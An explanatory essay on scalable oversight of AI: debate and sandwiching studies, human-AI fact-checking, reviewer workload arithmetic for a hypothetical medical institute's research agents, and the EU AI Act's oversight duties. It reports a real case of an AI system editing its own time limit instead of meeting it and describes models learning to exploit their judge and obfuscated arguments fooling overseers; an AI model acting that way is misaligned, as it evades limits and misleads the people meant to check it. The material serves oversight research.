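In *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, a model knows more about a task than a group of non-experts, but a group of experts knows enough to check its work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) builds a research programme around the idea. The non-experts use the model and the oversight technique the researchers are testing to do a task they could not do reliably alone. The experts take part only at the end, when they score the result. The researchers then revise the technique and repeat the experiment. A technique is good if it brings the non-experts' results close to what experts would have achieved.

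In the 2022 trial, people who could chat with a model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, participants who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a less encouraging explanation, that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy improves on the model alone only while people know things the model doesn't.

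Other researchers had people play the AI. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and reported in 2020 that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. Michael and colleagues (2023) also used human debaters, who could read a text that the judge saw only in short quotations. Their judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

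A judge who lacks the text could follow the whole argument if somebody supplied the missing facts. But an overseer of a much more capable AI might have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Recent studies therefore tend to use questions that the judges lack the expertise to answer.

### Debates with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, recruiting both those who accepted the scientific consensus and those who were sceptical of it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that most of the public knows little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started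 with a false general belief about their topic. In the main experiment, each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| Study | What the judges used | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
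| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, while a single adviser did not. The improvement in the later study is less impressive than it looks because the debate group happened to start below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Of its 92 judges, 38 were correct at first and 53 at the end. With so few people, the margin of error on the final percentage runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, so the result is still compatible with guessing.

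Accuracy rose more when Carro and colleagues pooled the judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, going from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so much of the research uses weaker models as judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe them as "stand-ins for human judges". Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they were poor stand-ins for a person who does not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy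 only when the judge model was capable enough. Results from model judges are useful for choosing which methods to try, but forecasts about human overseers need studies with human judges.

### When the AI is usually right

Consultancy is easy to outperform because an adviser who is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss. Real overseers will usually know that their AI is right more often than not, which gives them good reason to trust it and makes its mistakes harder to catch. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments.

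In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but the model alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did improve it in cases where the model was wrong. The researchers also examined 72 conversations after which the person answered correctly even though the model had originally chosen the wrong answer. In 40 of them, the person had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its various replies, or both. A more capable model may contradict itself less,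 which would leave overseers with fewer clues.

The other experiment came closer to a real job. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Those with the suggestions got 73 per cent right and the others 74 per cent, so the suggestions did not help, and neither group did better than the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

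The published version of *Confirmation Bias* cautions that its results apply only to the simple methods tested. The models are also old. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that an overseer with time, pay and internet access will catch an AI's mistakes.

### When AI help improves human raters

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got better results by choosing carefully which judgements to give people and what to show them. The task was to check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker that searched the web was right 87.7 per cent of the time, while individual human raters working without help averaged 75.1 per cent.

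The checker examined each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how much its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the checker was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of the human raters. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers then tried nine forms of AI help on the low-confidence sentences, with a separate group of about 70 raters for each. Raters without help averaged 69.3 per cent. Only one form significantly improved on this, raising the average to 73.3 per cent. It showed raters the checker's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. These raters did better than unaided raters when the checker's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

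Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the checker was right, at 86 per cent. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. This *over-reliance* cancelled out most of the benefit. A short debate did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help either, perhaps because the text was long and raters ignored it.

When people given the quotations rated the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. Some of them had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool averaged 82.7 per cent across all the sentences, up from 75.1 per cent. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the checker's full output with its verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate, whereas a designer who tested the tool only on beginners would have predicted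 a lasting benefit.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division of labour on a wider range of problems. Rishub Jain, who co-led the fact-checking study, also led this one. More than 420 members of the public answered questions that tested expert knowledge, comprehension of long documents and the ability to detect deception. GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9 per cent, the human raters' majority vote 49.9 per cent, and the best combination of the two 69.3 per cent. The study was far too small to tell whether the 0.4-point gain was real.

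There was little to gain because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably identify those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Showing people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure of raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, mostly because they accepted correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at the questions the model had got wrong. Experts might do better, since they are more likely to know something the model does not.

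Xu and colleagues also had the model divide questions into smaller parts and give people the parts it was unsure about. This helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. In one kind of task, people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. The parts the model produced were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none were about the suspicious behaviour. An overseer who depends on an AI to divide up the work can therefore do each part well and still miss the problem.

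People have similar difficulties when they check an agent's actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people looking for errors in the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

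### What the UK AI Security Institute wants tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats the weaknesses of human supervision as a research field. In its agenda, *Cognitive Science*, it asks whether AI developers should give more weight to confident raters, pool several raters' judgements, let raters talk to each other, or give them more time. It also asks whether people ask a model useful questions, and whether they tend to ignore an AI assistant or follow it uncritically. The studies by Carro and colleagues and Jain and colleagues have begun to answer some of these questions.

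Where models cannot yet carry out an oversight method, UK AISI wants people to play the models' parts. One candidate is a new form of debate meant to deal with *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater splits a claim into many steps, one of which is wrong. Both debaters may know that there is a mistake, but neither can find it in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the wrong one. The mathematics is promising, but the agenda lists the method as untested in practice.

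People are imperfect stand-ins for AI debaters. Barnes and Christiano had suggested preventing ambiguity through cross-examination, which means questioning a copy of a debater saved earlier in the debate. Researchers can save a copy of a model but not of a person. Small experiments may also miss important failures. Irving thinks that studies since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too weak to detect the problem, so their better results do not show that it has gone away.

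UK AISI also wants trials of people who audit suspicious actions by AI systems, which is the part of its agenda closest to an overseer's job. They may have to read unfamiliar code, and nearly everything they see may be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure.

### Predicting accuracy and predicting work

Most of these experiments measure how often a person judges correctly, so researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Much of what an AI produces can't be checked against a known answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on many tasks in alignment research, human approval does not show that the work is correct. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. Sandwiching has the same limit, because it needs experts who know more than the model.

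The questions also arrive one at a time, with no backlog. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues spent about 20 minutes checking each answer. A developer who spent that long on each of forty code changes would need more than 13 hours. Accuracy measured at 20 minutes per judgement is therefore weak evidence of what that developer would achieve in a working day.

Researchers usually include far more wrong answers in an experiment than an overseer would meet, because they need enough of them to study. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 90 per cent of both sound and faulty code changes. If half of the changes are faulty, as in a balanced experiment, nine out of ten rejections are justified. If only one change in a hundred is faulty, then in every thousand changes the reviewer rejects 9 of the 10 faulty ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so only one rejection in twelve is justified.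 The reviewer is as accurate as before, but most rejections now create unnecessary work, and colleagues may start to ignore them.

Overseers' work also changes if only their most confident judgements are accepted. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, judgements made with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about 28 per cent of judgements were that confident. A company that used this threshold would need another way to deal with the rest.

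Like short prototype studies, these experiments mostly leave out fatigue, loss of skill and changes in the organisation. The later round of fact-checking did capture a change in skill, but the raters were getting better at a task they still did by hand. An overseer who hands that task to an AI may get worse at it.

Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight" because "scalable" can also refer to handling a large number of outputs, which is a different challenge. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, likewise list limited attention and throughput separately from limited expertise. Researchers have concentrated on expertise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented case of a leading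 AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. But the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took many of their shortcuts because they had too much to read.

### Does accuracy have to come first?

Researchers who study scalable oversight could reasonably reply that accuracy has to come first. A better schedule doesn't help people who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out how debate might support an argument that a very capable AI is safe. One premise of that argument is good human input. If experiments showed that people cannot provide it, the argument would fail however well a company organised the work.

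This reply is right about negative results. If attentive, well-paid people cannot catch an AI's mistakes with 20 minutes for each answer, tired people with a backlog are unlikely to catch them. A positive result supports only the weaker conclusion that people can make the judgement under good conditions. They may not keep making it in a job without those conditions.

The reply is strongest for supervising training, where developers use judgements of a model's output to shape its behaviour. They can choose which outputs people judge, hire more raters and give them enough time, so conditions can stay close to those of an experiment. Debate may be useful here. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments in which AI judges supplied the training signal. Ordinary training eventually taught the model to exploit its judge, and accuracy collapsed, but training through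 debate prevented this. The paper leaves open whether the benefit extends to tasks whose answers nobody can check.

The reply is weaker for agents already in use, because their output arrives whether or not a reviewer is ready for it. Studying reviewers' work only after accuracy is settled would also run into Collingridge's dilemma, since by then companies may have set their staffing and deadlines around the agents.

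Researchers can study both at once to some extent. For *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), eight machine-learning researchers looked for planted errors in a research paper that an AI agent had written. Four worked from the code without AI tools, and four could also question AI auditors. As in the other experiments, the errors were known in advance, but the participants had to decide where to look and when to stop, as a real reviewer would. Eight people are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference between the groups. A larger version could give each participant several papers and too little time to check them all, which would show what reviewers leave unread as well as what they get wrong.

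## Designing oversight for an AI system that does not exist yet

Anyone planning oversight for a future AI system has to combine several of these methods, because each reveals only part of the overseer's job. The example in this section, including its numbers, is invented. A medical research institute expects to have a team of AI agents within two years. Given a question, such as whether a blood pressure drug makes older patients fall more often, the agents will choose the data and method, run the analysis and draft the findings. Today's agents can do much of this, but the institute expects the new ones to work for days without help and to use methods its staff barely know. One epidemiologist, a researcher who studies disease in populations, will oversee them.

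### A model of the oversight and two requirements

The institute begins with an abstraction hierarchy, which would normally describe the research and leave out the people who do it. Because the institute is designing the oversight itself, it includes human attention in the hierarchy as a limited resource, like oxygen on a spacewalk.

| Level | Entries for the oversight |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Keep unsound findings from reaching doctors; keep people able to halt or undo the agents' work |
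| Abstract function | Hours of attention against the number of analyses; the harm of a false finding against the cost of delay |
| Generalised function | Setting questions and limits, noticing faults, judging methods, undoing work, keeping skills up |
| Physical function | What the automatic checker can detect, the logs can record, the staff can understand and the backups can restore |
| Physical form | The particular hospital records, logs, screens and working hours |

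The institute draws a decision ladder for the function of judging methods. One question on it, "Does this method answer the question we asked?", leads to two requirements. The cognitive work requirement is to help the overseer judge whether a finding would still hold under the institute's usual method. The information relationship requirement is to show how many patients and hospitals contributed to each result, next to how many should have.

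The second requirement comes from a real failure: an agent used one fruit fly to represent a whole group and still got an acceptable answer. A count of the separate flies behind that answer would probably have exposed the shortcut. Passi and Singh want builders to pick out cues like this instead of displaying everything, and to let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. But designers can only choose cues for faults they have thought of, and more capable agents may fail in other ways, so the institute also invents an incident.

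### A future incident at the institute

Under the proposed rules, the overseer may pause any agent, but other researchers are waiting for the agents' work. On a Thursday afternoon, the data manager of one hospital reports that in March its staff changed how they record falls. The agents finished their analysis of the blood pressure drug on Monday. This hospital's records were more complete than those of the other eleven, so the agents used them to fill gaps in the others. The result agreed with earlier trials, and the automatic checker passed it. Three later analyses have built on it, and a committee that advises doctors will discuss the drug the next morning.

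The institute would give this story and the proposed rules to several epidemiologists, a data manager and somebody who sits on such committees, and ask what they would do first. The group could pause all the agents, which would delay everyone's work. It could pause only the analyses that used this hospital's data, if it could identify them. Or it could warn the committee, but tell it little more than that something may be wrong.

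If several groups ask for a list of every result that depends on one hospital, the institute has found a requirement that its model missed. If a group decides to ask the agents what they did, the researchers running the session should ask how the group would check the answer, because Passi and Singh warn that an agent's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

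### The arithmetic of attention

The incident concerns one bad analysis, but the overseer will have a whole week's output to deal with. Suppose that an automatic checker reads every finished analysis and flags the doubtful ones for the overseer. The overseer's workload then depends on five quantities:

- N, the number of tasks in a week
- p, the fault rate, which is the share of tasks with a serious fault
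- s, the detection rate, which is the share of faulty tasks that the checker flags
- f, the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound tasks that it flags by mistake
- t, the hours that the overseer needs to review one flag

The checker correctly flags N × p × s faulty tasks and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × f sound ones. This gives three formulas:

- flags = N[ps + (1 − p)f]
- hours = flags × t
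- precision = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

If 2 per cent of 400 tasks are faulty, 8 are faulty and 392 are sound. A checker with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent flags about 7 of the faulty tasks and 20 of the sound ones. Its precision, the share of flags that point to a real fault, is therefore about 7 in 27. Reviewing all 27 flags at 20 minutes each takes 9 hours.

Now suppose the agents improve, so that they complete ten times as many tasks and each task is a tenth as likely to contain a fault.

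| | First agents | Better agents | Better agents and a better checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week | 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Fault rate | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Faulty tasks | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Flags | 27 | 207 | 27 |
| Hours of review | 9 | 69 | 9 |
| Precision | 27% | 3.5% | 27% |

The number of faults is still 8, but the overseer's workload has grown almost eightfold, to more than one person can do in a week. Nearly all of the growth comes from false alarms on sound work. The workload will return to its earlier level only if the checker raises no more than about 20 false alarms among the 3,992 sound tasks, a rate of about 0.5 per cent. The checker's false alarm rate therefore has to fall tenfold, the same factor by which the agents' fault rate fell.

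The institute could set the checker to flag fewer tasks, but the checker would then usually miss more faults. If the detection rate fell to 60 per cent, about 3 faults a week would get past it instead of fewer than 1. The table also assumes that every review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing analyses with unfamiliar methods might take 40, which would double the 69 hours. Overseers also don't recognise every fault they look at. Most of Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved a dangerous command.

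The detection rate is also very hard to measure from ordinary work. With the better agents, the checker misses 0.8 faults a week among the roughly 3,800 tasks it does not flag. A reviewer picking those tasks at random would have to read about 4,700 on average to find one fault, which would take nearly 1,600 hours. Planting known faults would take much less time. With 50 planted faults, the institute could estimate a detection rate of 90 per cent to within about 8 percentage points, though only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

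### A staged test and a prediction that could fail

The 207 flags come to about 41 per working day. At 20 minutes each, an overseer can review 21 in seven hours. An overseer who took them in random order would reach only about half of the faulty ones. To include this workload in the test, the institute compares reviewers who get 41 flags a day with reviewers who get 5, the daily load with the first agents.

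The agents do not exist yet, so the institute prepares their output in advance. Today's agents draft the analyses, and specialists check them and plant the faults. Twelve epidemiologists then use the new screen, which shows the patient and hospital counts, for two days at each volume. Half begin with the busy days. Each two-day block contains three planted faults, about the rate in the example, for a total of 36 at each volume.

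Before the test, the institute records a prediction that, at 41 flags a day, reviewers will reject at least 27 of the 36 faulty analyses and no more than a tenth of the sound ones they review. The limit on rejecting sound analyses is needed because a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting everything. Reviewers who spent 20 minutes on each flag in random order would catch about 18 faults at best, so a score of 27 would suggest that the screen had helped them read faster or better choose which flags to review.

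Any lower score makes the prediction false, but chance alone could shift the result by four or five. The institute would therefore probably repeat the test after a score of 25, but it should redesign the screen after a score of 18. Even a success would cover only four days of work by people who knew they were being tested, so the institute should repeat the measurement with planted faults once the overseer has done the real job for six months.

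### Designing around the overseer's limits

Researchers disagree about how to keep such a job manageable. Mitchell and colleagues would design agents, and the workplaces that use them, around the limits of human attention. Software could prompt overseers to write down their own view before it shows them the agent's, or to say what evidence would change their minds before they give an important approval. Employers could limit session length, rotate people between tasks and have them do some work without AI. They could also prevent people from approving work that benefits them.

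Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to test overseers, and treating a missed one as a reason for a break or retraining. Planted errors and compulsory breaks work even when the overseer's judgement is already slipping.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will get used to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it goes along. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. Pilots found the Boeing 767 easier after six months, which suggests that people adapt better than this argument implies. But the aircraft stayed the same, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

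The objection that overseers lack more than attention is harder to answer. A rested epidemiologist who thinks carefully about an unfamiliar method may still be unable to tell whether it is sound. Many of the measures also take time. Spending five minutes writing down a view on each of the 207 flags would add 17 hours to the overseer's week. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks: users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder, and monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. Planted errors look like the most worthwhile measure on their list because they take little time and measure something the institute would otherwise hardly ever see.

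### Planning for the failures that overseers miss

Passi and Singh treat failure as an ordinary part of working with agents. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and can go wrong at either step. For example, Sakana AI set a time limit on the experiments of its automated researcher, the AI Scientist. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Better agents will fail less often, but Passi and Singh argue that people may then become complacent and find the remaining failures harder to notice.

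They therefore want organisations to decide beforehand which errors they can tolerate, what counts as an incident, and who may halt an agent or require it to redo its work. Organisations should make access to the agent's logs a condition of buying it and give overseers paid time for the job. Without these arrangements, the overseer risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures that others had more power to prevent.

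This is good advice for any organisation, but most of it applies only after somebody has noticed a failure. If nobody at the institute rechecks a false finding, there will be no incident to investigate. And if doctors have already changed their prescriptions, better records will not undo the harm to patients. The institute needs another way to discover its mistakes, such as comparing each important finding with new hospital data six months later. It also needs firm limits on what may leave the building without a person's approval.

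### Keeping people in charge of the direction

Some AI safety researchers want people to guide AI agents' research while it is under way, as well as check the results. They distinguish research with a fixed goal from exploration, in which a team of agents follows many branching ideas and no final test shows whether it went the right way. An early mistake can spoil everything the agents build on it. A person who helps choose which ideas to follow may therefore prevent more bad work than one who reads the reports at the end.

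The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already did something similar when they planned tasks with their agents. At the institute, an hour spent agreeing on how to handle gaps in hospital records could have prevented the incident with the blood pressure drug, while an hour of reviewing flags would have covered three analyses.

Steering helps only while the person has better judgement than the agents about what to pursue. If the agents catch up, a person's choices could make the research worse as well as slower, and competitors who leave people out will move faster. Supporters of steering reply that even an excellent human researcher can drift from an employer's goals when left alone for months. That is a strong argument for having people keep setting the goals and limits, but a weaker one for having them choose every branch. The overseer can also lose influence without anyone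 deciding they should, for instance by always picking from the agents' list of suggested next steps.

### Handing more of the checking to AI

On these numbers, more checking by AI is the better option, because the institute cannot hire ten times as many epidemiologists whenever the agents produce ten times as much. Suppose it adds a second checker with the same error rates as the first, and the overseer sees only the analyses that both flag. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, the combined false alarm rate falls to 0.25 per cent and the detection rate to 81 per cent. For 4,000 tasks, that means about 16 flags and less than six hours of review. But the number of faults that get past the checkers rises from 0.8 to 1.5 a week, which the institute might accept for minor analyses.

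However, the checkers may not be independent. Two checkers built from similar models may both accept the same wrong shortcut, leaving the overseer with little to review and no idea that anything is wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written on behalf of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, even in safety evaluations. It warns that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. The paper calls for research on how to verify it, which implies that nobody has a dependable method yet.

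With 4,000 analyses a week, the institute has little choice but to let AI do most of the reading, but it can still decide how to use the overseer's time. The largest part should probably go to agreeing on questions and methods with the agents, because one such decision can affect hundreds of analyses. Planted faults can test both the checkers and the overseer, though they will not reveal a blind spot shared by the people who plant them.

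### Decisions that survive a wrong forecast

The institute does not know how many analyses to expect, or whether its staff will understand them. It could plan for three futures: 400 analyses a week by familiar methods, 4,000 by familiar methods, and 400 by methods that nobody on the staff understands. The patient counts and the list of dependent results are useful in all three, so the institute can build them now. A screen for faster reading would help mainly in the second future. In the third, extra reading time would not help much, and the institute might accept a finding only after testing it on data the agents had never seen.

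The institute should also prefer choices that it can reverse. Casper and Mindermann describe proposals to group an agent's actions so that people can undo them together, and to run the stop control on a system that the agent cannot tamper with. The institute could also hold each finding for a week before release and keep its old analysis process in working order. But nobody can take back advice that doctors have already followed, so the institute should require human approval before release, even if it drops approval for earlier steps.

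Casper and Mindermann would let organisations relax their approval requirements as agents prove reliable. The principle is sensible, but reliability takes a long time to prove when faults are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below 0.2 per cent, people would have to check about 1,500 randomly chosen analyses and find no faults. At 20 minutes each, that would take 500 hours. When the developer replaces the model, much of that evidence may no longer apply.

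The overseer's own skills also need protection, since the institute may have to fall back on them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. In the simulator tests, airline pilots retained their handling skills better than the thinking that went with them, so the epidemiologist should practise choosing and criticising methods more than writing code. One unaided analysis a month would be a modest start, and a colleague could mark it to check whether the epidemiologist was keeping the skill.

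Finally, the institute should decide in advance when it will reconsider the whole arrangement. It could hold a review in any of these cases:

- six months have passed since the last review, even if all seems well
- the developer has replaced the model
- flags have taken more than 15 hours a week for three weeks in a row
- the overseer has missed more than a quarter of the last 20 planted faults
- the overseer cannot explain the method behind a finding that the institute is about to release

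The institute also needs to agree beforehand on a consequence for each case, such as halving the number of analyses, and to name a person with the authority to impose it. Changes will be harder to agree on once other researchers depend on the agents' output.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Organisations in the European Union will not have a completely free choice. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online guide to the Act, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

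- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers allowed exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that organisations that use high-risk systems must also give overseers enough training, authority and support.

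None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before the first were due to begin in August 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. For a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only if somebody significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

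Lawmakers said one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The law might not cover the institute's agents, because the high-risk category depends on what a system is for, not how capable it is. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Article 14 can therefore apply to a simple program that ranks job applicants but not to a far more capable research agent.

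Even where the article applies, a provider could supply everything on the list and still leave one overseer with 69 hours of flags a week. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or review time, so a regulator who objected that nobody could oversee such a system effectively would have no specific threshold to cite. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because people can know about the bias and still give in to it. A way to stop an agent is useful only to somebody who can tell when to use it, as Passi and Singh point out about pause buttons. The unfinished standards could fill some of these gaps by requiring providers to state how many hours of review their systems create and how many planted faults overseers catch in that time.
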